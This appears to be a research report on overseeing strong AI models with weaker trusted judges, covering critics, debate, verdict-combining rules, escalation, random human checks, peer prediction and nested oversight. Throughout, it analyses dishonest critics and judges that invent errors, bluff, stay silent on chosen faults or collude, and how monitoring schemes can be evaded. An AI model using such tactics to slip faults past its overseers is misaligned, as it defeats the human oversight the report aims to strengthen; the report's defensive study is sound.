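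In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary 2026 experiments, however, training with a fixed critic, one that didn't learn alongside the policy, worked no better than training without a critic. Arcadia used only 28 problems in its main analysis and chose among at most 20 solutions at a time. Reinforcement learning gives a policy far more opportunity to find arguments that a fixed critic can't answer, so we would not rely on one through a long training run.

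Debate can also improve the weak supervisor before it labels anything. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a weak model with arguments from a debate between strong models as extra context. They found that debate helped the weak model extract trustworthy information from an untrustworthy strong model, and that combining several weak models made better use of long arguments. The method improved results on the language tasks used by Burns and colleagues, but those are classification tasks, where recovering the performance gap has generally been easiest.

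### Silent and misleading critics

Most of these critics were meant to find real flaws, or at least to win by any argument that worked. Kenton and colleagues' training experiment also included a critic prompted to convince the judge that wrong solutions were right and right solutions were wrong.

At first this critic behaved much like a silent one. It made vague, pedantic complaints about the wording of problems and often overlooked or accepted obvious mathematical errors. Later in training it invented arithmetic errors and bluffed. The researchers had weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning to a few words, and it accepted many of the invented errors as real and became less accurate. Further training didn't correct the critic. The policy still reached about the same peak accuracy as it did with an honestly prompted critic, perhaps because solving the problem remained the easiest way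 to get a reward.

This is only partly reassuring. The judge's accuracy, which is what matters in a release decision or a misconduct review, got worse. The researchers also acknowledge that an instruction to mislead is a fairly mild test. A dishonest critic would presumably help with nearly every fault and stay quiet about a few that mattered to it, and none of these experiments tested that behaviour.

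A critic can also learn to deceive from its reward alone, without being told to. When the judge was weakened and the critic had its normal prompt, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the question.

How much damage a silent critic does depends on whether the judge relaxes. If the weak judge checks less carefully because it expects the critic to speak up, it may catch fewer than the 70 faults it would find alone. Suppose that it catches 86 with an honest critic but only 50 with a silent one. Using the earlier break-even formula, with *k* at 1, the critic is worth having if its probability of being dishonest is below:

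*p*\* = (0.30 − 0.14) / (0.50 − 0.14) = 44%

That is twice the 22% for using the strong model as the judge, but the scheme does not offer the unlimited safety it seems to. The figure of 50 is an assumption, but gpt-oss-20b's checking rate fell from 82% to 31% when a critic was present, so it would be unwise to assume that a judge keeps checking at the same rate.

The developer can largely prevent this by having the judge grade the output alone first, then letting critiques add flags but not remove them. The judge's miss rate then stays the same if the critic says nothing or endorses the output, and a decoy can't distract the judge from a flaw it has already found. A dishonest critic can still cause false alarms, which matters most in training, where it could use them to discourage good behaviour it disliked.

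### Using the weak model as the critic

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* reverses the roles. A strong model answers a question, a weak model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak critic doesn't have to know the right answer. It might just suggest that a condition is missing or that a case needs checking.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Phi-4 got 61.6% of answers right at its first attempt and 72.1% after a critique from a much smaller model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems, with a critic that could solve only 40% of the 60 itself.

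Some of the improvement may come from having a second try, since the paper didn't test the strong model revising without a critique. Its test of bad critiques helps to check this. With 16 attempts per question, and counting a question as solved if any attempt was right, Phi-4 scored 77.8% on IFEval without critiques and 90.8% with them. It still scored 88.0% when the researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, on questions where they could find any. On GPQA Diamond, such critiques eliminated the gain. Critique quality seems to matter much more for hard reasoning than for following instructions.

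The researchers then trained strong models on the most useful critiques, which raised average accuracy by up to 7 points on IFEval and 4 on other GPQA questions. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so they needed the correct answers, which a developer with only the weak model's opinion would not have.

The study shows that critiques from a weak, trusted model can improve a cooperative strong model's work, but not that the weak model can tell good work from bad. The strong model controls the revisions, so a deceptive one could hide a fault by ignoring the critique or changing something else. The method may reduce the number of unintentional mistakes that reach the judge, but it can't replace the judge.

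### Setting up and testing a critic

The developer should first have the trusted judge grade outputs with verified labels, without critiques, as a baseline. Without this baseline, comparing the critic with consultancy or with no explanation can make it look more useful than it is. The critic should then grade the same outputs. If it is no better than the judge at telling sound outputs from faulty ones, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that its critiques probably won't help.

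Each critique should point to evidence that the judge can check, such as an exact quotation, a failing input or a line in a transcript. CriticGPT attached every comment to a quoted passage. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation is real, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments. Running the code can confirm that an input makes it fail. The developer can discard critiques that fail these checks before the judge sees them, which would have kept the invented quotations in the training experiment from reaching the judge. A real quotation can still be misleading, so the judge has to check whether it supports the critique.

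The critic should be able to reason privately before writing. In Arcadia's experiment it couldn't, because of cost, and it often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge treated everything in the critique as suspect. Limiting the critique's length also helps, though 150 words may be too few for a complicated bug.

The developer can measure a critic's silence by planting known flaws and counting how many it reports. As when testing a judge, the developer should present the same flaws under different conditions. Suppose a critic reports 180 of 200 planted flaws when the output seems to come from an unrelated model, but 150 of 200 when it seems to come from the critic's own family. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 22. Lack of skill can't easily explain this difference, but unintended favouritism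 could, so the developer should also vary the apparent consequences of the result. The developer can also ask the critic separately whether the output contains any flaw. If it answers yes but can't name one, it may have detected more than it reported.

The critic may recognize planted flaws and report only those. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and found that small models struggled but performance improved steadily with model size. Part of that improvement may reflect better bug-finding, but a strong critic could plausibly learn to tell planted flaws from real ones. Some test flaws should therefore be real ones that people found in earlier outputs.

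The developer should also test how often the judge accepts false critiques of sound outputs. If it accepts 20% of them, as in the running example, a critic that invents a flaw in every sound output could raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 24%. A judge that accepts half of the false critiques is probably not ready to work with an untrusted critic.

Adding a second critic from another company makes a flaw less likely to go unreported, because both critics would have to miss it. Two copies of one model offer much less protection, because they will probably miss the same flaws. Critics from different companies may still share training data and blind spots, so the developer should count how many planted flaws both miss. Two critics also report more false flaws than one. If each independently reports a false flaw in 10% of sound outputs, the judge will have at least one false critique to reject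 in 19% of them.

Finally, the developer should compare the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate with and without critiques on a fresh set of labelled outputs. If critiques don't lower the miss rate, the critic may be missing the same flaws as the judge, or the judge may be unable to check the critic's claims. The developer can tell which by checking whether the critic reported the planted flaws. If it did and the judge still passed the outputs, a stronger critic is unlikely to help, and the money is better spent on tools or training for the judge.

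## Splitting the grading between a trusted and an untrusted judge

A critic only argues, and the trusted judge still decides every grade. A developer can also let both judges grade and combine their verdicts by a fixed rule. The rule determines how many faults get through if the strong judge is honest, and how much damage that judge can do if it isn't.

### Rules for combining two verdicts

Suppose both judges grade all 10,000 outputs in the running example, and an output is flagged if either judge flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss a fault 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the time, so 3 of the 100 faults get through. If the weak judge misses every fault the strong judge misses, 10 get through, as with the strong judge alone. A dishonest strong judge that passed everything would not remove the weak judge's flags, so misses cannot exceed 30.

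Using both judges produces more false alarms. If their errors are independent, the two judges together flag 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 = 7.9% of the sound outputs, or 777 instead of the weak judge's 495. A dishonest strong judge could also flag every sound output, but people would soon notice, except in training, where nobody checks most flags.

The developer could instead have the strong judge review only what the weak judge flagged, and drop any flag the strong judge disagrees with. If the two judges' errors are independent, this cuts false alarms to about 15. But the strong judge would wrongly clear 7 of the 70 faults the weak judge caught, and a dishonest one could clear all 70.

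Escalation is a middle course in which the weak judge grades everything but refers the outputs it is unsure about to the strong judge, whose verdict on those is final. Suppose the weak judge refers 1,000 outputs: 20 of the 30 faults it would miss, 20 of the 70 it would catch, and 960 sound outputs, 300 of which it would wrongly flag. The other 10 faults it misses get through without reaching the strong judge. An honest strong judge misses 4 of the 40 referred faults, so 14 get through in total. A dishonest one can pass all 40, for a total of 50. The developer can bring that back down to 30 by letting the strong judge add flags to the referred outputs but not remove them, although the 300 wrong flags then stay in place too.

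Finally, the strong judge could grade everything alone while people check a random 5% of what it passes. The table below compares these schemes. "Shared errors" means the weak judge misses everything the strong one misses.

| Scheme | Faults missed, independent errors | Faults missed, shared errors | False alarms, independent errors | Most faults missed if strong judge is dishonest | Most false alarms if it is dishonest |
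|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 30 | 30 | 495 | 30 | 495 |
| Strong judge alone | 10 | 10 | 297 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Either judge's flag counts | 3 | 10 | 777 | 30 | 9,900 |
| Strong judge reviews weak judge's flags | 37 | 30 | 15 | 100 | 495 |
| Weak judge escalates unsure cases | 14 | 10–20 | 224 | 50 | 1,155 |
| Escalation, but strong judge can't remove flags | 12 | 10–20 | 515 | 30 | 1,155 |
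| Strong judge, with people checking 5% of passes | 9.5 | 9.5 | 297 | 95 | 9,900 |

If missed faults matter most, few rules do better than counting a flag from either judge. Even in an unlucky case, where the judges share their misses but not their false alarms, this rule catches 20 more faults than the weak judge alone and raises 282 more false alarms, or about 14 per extra fault. The cap of 30 holds only if the weak judge grades without seeing the strong judge's verdict, and if nobody replaces the weak judge with something cheaper because the strong one seems to be doing well.

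A developer with too many flags can still use the strong judge to sort them. If the judges' errors are independent, both judges flag 78 outputs, and 63 of those are faulty. People can check those 78 first and work through the rest as time allows. A dishonest strong judge could then delay the review of a faulty output but couldn't remove it from the queue.

Having both judges grade everything also lets the developer test the strong one without extra grading. Every fault that the weak judge flags and a person confirms comes from real work, so it has none of the signs that give a planted fault away. An honest strong judge should miss about 7 of the 70, or fewer if the two judges tend to miss the same faults. If it misses 25, the developer should find out why. The test can't detect a strong judge that misgrades only where it predicts the weak judge will miss the fault too.

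### Why judges make the same mistakes

The difference between 3 missed faults and 10 depends entirely on how far the judges' errors overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of overlap that allows for the fact that two accurate models will agree often anyway:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

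Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If two models with the same accuracy match on 91%, they are 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

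On the 100 faulty outputs in the running example, the two judges would agree on 66 by chance, and on 80 if the weak judge missed every fault the strong one missed. Their similarity would be only 0.41 in the second case, because the weak judge also makes 20 errors of its own. So even when similarity is modest, the weak judge can fail to catch any of the faults the strong judge misses.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. They measured each judge's similarity to those models on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from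 Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

This suggests one reason judges share errors. A judge without a reference answer may accept mistakes it would make itself, so two judges with the same false belief will both pass answers based on it. An evaluated model with the same belief will keep producing those answers.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and the cause remains unclear. The models are now old, and because the study compared models of similar accuracy, it doesn't show how similar a weak judge's mistakes are to those of a much stronger one.

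More recent work has found the same problem in panels of judges. A common way to express it is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, that number is:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured 3.51 for a panel of ten open-weight judges, and notes that even a unanimous verdict is worth only that much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about 2.2. On one data set, its panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single member 71.8%. On another, the best member beat the panel. Weighting the votes differently didn't help, because the votes lacked the information needed to do better.

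As with a pair of critics, the developer can measure how much the judges' errors overlap by counting the verified faults that both miss. With 400 faults, the judges in the running example would both miss about 12 if their errors were independent and 40 if they were fully shared, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

### What a guarantee on escalation covers

Most research on escalation aims to save money by having a cheap judge grade first and sending the hard cases to an expensive one. If the first judge is a trusted one, the same design limits an untrusted judge to the cases the trusted judge can't grade reliably. Both uses require the first judge to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

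In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that judges usually overestimate how often people will agree with them. This was true whether they measured a judge's confidence by the probability it gave to its verdict or by asking it how confident it was. They got better estimates by having the judge simulate several people, prompting it with a few examples of each person's preferences, and averaging the resulting probabilities, so that confidence is low when the simulated people disagree.

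They then used about 500 comparisons with human labels to set each judge's confidence threshold. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it gradually. At each step they calculated an upper limit on how often the judge disagreed with the human majority, and they stopped before that limit exceeded the risk the user had accepted. When a judge's confidence falls below its threshold, the next judge takes over. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

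On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 judged 17.5% of those comparisons, and the much weaker Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 judged the rest. With a target of 80%, a cascade without GPT-4 judged 68% of comparisons for about an eighth of GPT-4's cost. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) has since met such targets more reliably, using newer judges and a confidence estimate learned from data.

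The guarantee is narrower than it sounds:

- It covers only the comparisons on which the cascade gives a verdict. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the other 37% got none, and those were also the ones on which people disagreed with each other more.
- It promises agreement with the majority of human annotators, who can be wrong.
- It assumes that the labelled examples resemble the work to be graded. Jung and colleagues calibrated on some models' answers and tested on others', and the targets still held more than 90% of the time, but a much stronger new model could be a bigger change than that.
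- It limits the average rate of disagreement and doesn't limit which verdicts are wrong.

That last limit matters a lot when faults are rare. In the running example, a judge that passed everything would easily satisfy a 95% guarantee, and so would a dishonest judge that passed only a few selected faults. A developer should therefore set a separate limit for the miss rate, which requires several hundred faulty examples.

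Somebody also has to deal with the cases that no judge is sure about. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for judges that mark answers right or wrong, and lets an unsure judge search the web before it abstains. Cases that are still uncertain are flagged for human review, but the experiments left them out. In real use, reviewing them may be the most expensive part of the scheme.

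### A cascade that saved money but not mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested escalation with current models. The first judge was Jev, a decision model that gives a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The fallback was one of three inexpensive LLMs: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges graded 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, such as whether a reply was engaging. The pairs came from seven benchmarks with human judgments, divided into nine sets.

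Jev was a promising first judge because it graded everything for about 6 cents, while the LLMs cost between 29 and 325 times as much, and its confidence predicted its errors fairly well on most sets. The researchers tested a cascade that passed Jev's low-confidence cases to an LLM, choosing the confidence threshold on one half of the data and testing it on the other. The cascade beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 percentage points and did worse on six of the nine sets. Even when the threshold was chosen using the test answers, the gain with these fallbacks was no more than 2.7 points. Replacing the fallbacks with the same companies' more expensive models led to similar results.

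The reason is simple arithmetic. On the cases that Jev hands over, the cascade and the fallback give the same verdict, so any difference between them comes from the cases that Jev keeps:

gain over the fallback = share of verdicts kept × (first judge's accuracy on them − fallback's accuracy on them)

The first judge has to be confidently right where the fallback is wrong, and this hardly ever happened. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of Jev's errors, the 12 most confident from each of the seven sets with graded scales. The three LLMs repeated the wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The median of the three LLMs' grades matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84.

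Some of Jev's confident errors may not be errors. Of the 72 that several people had graded, the graders disagreed with each other on 62, so the "correct" grade was debatable. Debatable grades are less likely to explain the results from a separate sample of chatbot replies to health questions, where physicians agreed unanimously on 11 of 12 items. The LLMs still repeated Jev's error in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with the 10 expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. The problem was smaller with a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. The LLMs repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, but no more than chance would predict on one set of student essays.

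On seven of the nine sets, the cascade roughly matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost, usually losing between 0.2 and 1.8 points of accuracy. This helps a developer who wants to keep an untrusted judge away from most of the work, because accepting the trusted judge's confident verdicts without a stronger review loses little accuracy. But the running example, in which the weak judge is unsure about 20 of its 30 misses and the strong judge catches nearly all of those 20, is probably too optimistic. If the weak judge were unsure about only 5 of the 30, escalation would leave at least 25 faults undetected even with a perfect strong judge.

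### Random checks by people

Combining judges can't catch a fault that all of them miss, so people have to check some outputs that no judge flagged. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes this argument about medical systems, where teams often ask clinicians to settle only uncertain cases and disagreements between judges. It recommends also checking a random sample of unflagged cases and another of cases where the judges agreed, and hiding the judge's verdict from the people who check. In a study of mammogram readings, incorrect suggestions from an AI roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

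Random checks remove few faults directly. If people check 5% of what the strong judge passes, they find about 5% of the faults it missed, so a judge that passed all 100 faults in a batch would still let about 95 through. The checks are more useful if they can trigger a regrade of the whole batch. If the developer regrades by other means whenever the checks find three or more faults, an honest strong judge that missed 10 faults would trigger a regrade about 1% of the time, while one that passed all 100 would trigger it 88% of the time. This rule makes the number of faults a dishonest judge could reliably get through much smaller than 95. But a judge that deliberately passed only a few dangerous outputs would still probably escape notice.

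When two judges grade every output, checking a sample of the outputs that both pass is a slow way to find faults. If the judges' errors are independent, about 9,100 outputs pass both, including 3 faulty ones. A random sample of 500 has only a 16% chance of containing at least one of these. If the judges share errors and 10 faulty outputs remain, the chance is 43%. A sample with no faults is therefore weak evidence that the judges' errors are independent. The checks are better at detecting a sudden deterioration than at confirming that the judges are working well, but their labels can also be used to correct the estimated fault rate.

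Random checks can also change what a model learns. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) analyses an auditor that screens a solver's answers before an outside judge, which could be a person, rules on them. The judge sees every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. An auditor that flags nothing can't reduce the checking below that share, and training can penalize both the solver and the auditor when a check finds a fault the auditor missed. The penalty has to be large if few answers are checked. If people check 5% of unflagged answers, a model that gains 1 from each undetected fault still benefits on average unless it loses more than 19 for each detected one. The penalty also works only on a model that training can still change, and only if the model can't tell which answers people will check.

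### Peer prediction

All the schemes so far ask somebody whether an output is good. Peer prediction, a method that economists developed to get honest answers from people when nobody can verify them, asks how much one answer helps to predict another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adapted it to language models. It works as follows:

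1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
2. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before it has seen any other answer.
3. The expert reads a second participant's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. The second participant's score is the change in the logarithm of the probability.
5. The procedure repeats for every pair of participants, and each participant's score is its total.

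In symbols:

score = sum of [log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)]

Suppose the expert gives another participant's answer a probability of 10%. If reading an honest answer raises this to 20%, the honest participant earns log 2, or about 0.69. If reading a misleading answer lowers it to 5%, the deceptive participant loses the same amount. The expert only has to detect that one answer makes another less surprising, which is much easier for a weak model than grading which answer is correct.

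Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives them a higher expected score. When beliefs differ, a similar result holds approximately if there are enough participants and experts. These results strictly apply only to models that are trying to raise their scores, so experiments have to test whether the method works on a finished model.

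In those experiments, participants with 2 to 27 billion parameters answered questions either honestly or under instructions to deceive. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing at distinguishing honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies heavily on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more. They saw a similar trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

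The method also worked as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. An expert with only 0.135 billion parameters was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy, and it did better than a 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge.

The comparison is less one-sided for recognizing correct answers than for catching deception. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

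| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction is the better method with the three smallest models and the worse one with the others. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, it gave correct answers lower scores on average. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so their ranking matters more than their size. Averaged over topics within each subject, scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). A developer therefore needs some verified labels to choose an expert and to check whether the method works on the task.

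Collusion is the most serious weakness. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs, which assume only one participant lies, don't cover participants who lie together. In a test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the method penalized deceptive copies when they were a minority but rewarded them when they made up half the group or more. With a much smaller expert, the method still favoured honesty when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

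The deceptive copies in that test had the same instructions, so their answers predicted each other without any secret agreement. Peer prediction could also reward strong models that share an honest mistake, and the rubric judges repeated one another's confident errors almost every time. We therefore wouldn't use it on a group made up mostly of one company's models. Its scores are also relative, so they can show that one model is more truthful than another but don't identify the 100 faulty outputs among 10,000. A developer could reasonably use peer prediction to compare several untrusted judges by their written verdicts, with the trusted weak model as the expert, although nobody seems to have tested it on judges yet.

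## Projecting the gap as evaluated models improve

The error rates a developer measures today apply to today's outputs. Next year's models will make different mistakes, and a trusted judge that misses 30% of faults now may miss a much larger share then. The size of the increase depends on how fast the evaluated models improve and how often the developer replaces the judge.

### A constant lag and a frozen judge

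The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A 10-point rise should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

Suppose that a developer always accepts a new trusted judge a fixed time after the release of an equally capable frontier model. This delay is the lag, and the judge then stays a constant distance behind the frontier:

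gap = rate of progress × lag

Epoch AI estimates the rate of improvement at 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate was about 15 points a year since April 2024. At these rates, a six-month lag means a gap of 7 to 7.5 points.

If the developer never replaces the judge, the gap keeps growing. A judge frozen at GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was 17 points behind by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The gap is probably wider now that GPT-6.2 Astra is out. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives its release date as 17 November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of multistep professional work.

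Most developers will be somewhere between these two scenarios, because they replace judges occasionally. The gap is then smallest just after a replacement and largest just before the next one:

- smallest gap = rate × lag
- largest gap = rate × (lag + time between replacements)

If the trusted judge lags by six months and is replaced once a year, the gap grows from about 7 points to 21 or 22 before the next replacement narrows it. A developer who reports only the six-month lag would understate the largest gap by a factor of three.

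A small recent model can be as far behind as an old large one. GPT-5.4 Nano scored 146.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 156.5, although OpenAI released them less than two weeks apart. Choosing the smaller model means using a judge that is about 10 points weaker, a gap equal to about eight months of progress.

The rate of progress may also change. Before April 2024, the index rose only about 8 points a year, and at that rate a six-month lag would equal 4 points. The rate could also rise. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cites a METR estimate that AI speeds up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Faster research doesn't raise the index in proportion, since progress also depends on computing power. But if the index rose even 50% faster than it does now, a six-month lag would equal about 11 points.

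The index is too imprecise for small differences to mean much. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is nearly as wide as the gap from a six-month lag. Epoch also refits the whole scale when it adds results, so a model's score can change without a retest. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 in Epoch's table of the frontier trend and 154.0 on an Epoch AI page about the acceleration. A developer comparing two models should take both scores from the same edition of the index.

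### From index points to missed faults

No published formula converts index points into judge errors. The index doesn't measure grading ability, and Epoch warns that specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained to grade could therefore be a better judge than one would predict from its score.

When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. By this rough conversion, a model 7 points ahead of its judge can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long, and one 17 points ahead can handle tasks more than 10 times as long. The relationship may have changed since then, and it doesn't provide a miss rate.

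The evidence for the direction of the change is better than the evidence for its size. As already described, judges rejected fewer wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason. Weak models often made surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a judge can notice without understanding the problem. These errors became rarer as the models improved.

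When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model planting faults, every judge became less accurate, by 17.8 percentage points on average. The two models are about 18 points apart on Epoch's index, so the judges lost about one percentage point of accuracy per index point. We wouldn't rely on this as a conversion rate, because it compares only two models, from different companies, and both were planting faults on request.

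The developer can fit their own conversion by repeating the accuracy test whenever a new model arrives. Epoch does something similar when it fits a curve relating index values to scores on each benchmark. The curve is logistic, which means that it is steep in the middle and flattens near 0% and 100%. For a miss rate *m*, the equivalent is:

log(*m* / (1 − *m*)) = *a* + *b* × evaluated model's index − *c* × judge's index

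To estimate *a*, *b* and *c*, the developer needs miss rates for several judges on verified faults from several evaluated models. The tasks, prompts and false-alarm rate should stay the same throughout, or the developer may mistake the effects of changing them for differences between the models.

Suppose a judge misses 30% of faults when the evaluated model is 7 points ahead and 50% when a newer one is 17 points ahead. The fitted curve predicts that it will miss 64% at 24 points, but if each measurement used 100 faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 79%. Two measurements are enough to show that the judge misses more faults as models improve, but the prediction is too imprecise for planning a year ahead.

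The sizes of *b* and *c* also determine whether a constant lag is enough to keep the miss rate from rising. If they are equal, the miss rate depends only on the gap, so it stays the same as long as the judge improves as fast as the evaluated model. If *b* is larger, the miss rate rises even when the gap is constant. With *b* at 0.10 and *c* at 0.08, a 30% miss rate would become 36% after one year and 43% after two if both models improve by 14.5 points a year.

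The developer could also replace the evaluated model's index with its success rate on the tasks themselves. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, which examines how well fine-tuned judges perform on newer models, measures strength this way. Its models fell into two groups, with success rates of 17–26% and 42–50%. That division makes it easy to compare old models with new ones, but a developer who wants to know the shape of the curve should also include models of intermediate strength.

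### Separate ratings for the overseer and the overseen

The question of whether *b* or *c* is larger also arises when the evaluated model is actively trying to get past its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one model oversees and another tries to defeat the oversight. Each model played both roles against the others, and received a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players matters:

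chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(overseen model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400</sup>)

When the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then asked how each rating depends on a model's general ability, which they measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They proposed a curve with three phases. Below some minimum ability, a model can't play the game, and small improvements make no difference. Above that minimum, the rating rises in a straight line. Once the model plays as well as possible, the rating stops rising, as it would for a perfect player of noughts and crosses. They tested this on a simple counting game, for which the models wrote programs. The results mostly followed the predicted curve, and the ratings levelled off once models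 had found the best strategy.

The slope of the middle phase differed between roles and between games. The table covers the four main games: Mafia, a party game where players try to identify a hidden opponent; debate, where the judge is the overseer; a game where one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it; and a simulated story where an AI system tries to escape its monitor.

| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Overseen model's rating as ability rises |
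|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat |
| Hidden flaws in code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Simulated escape | Rises | Stays flat |

These differences have several causes. Debaters argue against each other, so Engels and colleagues expected their rating to stay flat. In the escape story, strong and weak models used similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones didn't win more often. In the code game, stronger models were better at writing hidden flaws that worked, but the overseer was no less likely to catch their working flaws than those of weaker models. That seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. But the hidden flaws were simple and often obvious to people, so stronger models may not have had much room to be subtle.

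For a developer, a task like debate is the better case, because replacing the judge with a more capable one narrows the gap. On a task like the code game, the gap can widen even when the judge's general ability improves as fast as the evaluated model's. Even in debate, a more capable judge didn't reliably help, since on one of the four question sets the judges' rating hardly rose with ability.

### Nested oversight

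A developer who can't oversee a very capable model directly could do it in stages. The trusted judge checks a slightly stronger model, which becomes the next trusted judge if it passes, and then checks a stronger one still. This is nested oversight. Each stage is easier than overseeing the most capable model in a single step, but every stage has to succeed, because a dishonest model that passes one check will carry out the next. If the stages are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of their separate chances:

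chance of success = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>

Five stages that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 59% of the time. For 90% overall, each stage would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

Adding stages can therefore help or hurt. The next table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a model 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, assuming that ratings in both roles rise one point for each point of ability. In the second column, the overseer's role is easier, so an overseer is rated 400 points above an equally capable opponent. In the third column, neither role is easier.

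| Stages | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

When a judge can beat a model of its own ability, four stages of nested oversight nearly quadruple the chance of success, but eight are too many. If the judge lacks that advantage, every added stage makes failure more likely, so nested oversight is worth trying mainly on tasks where the judge has it.

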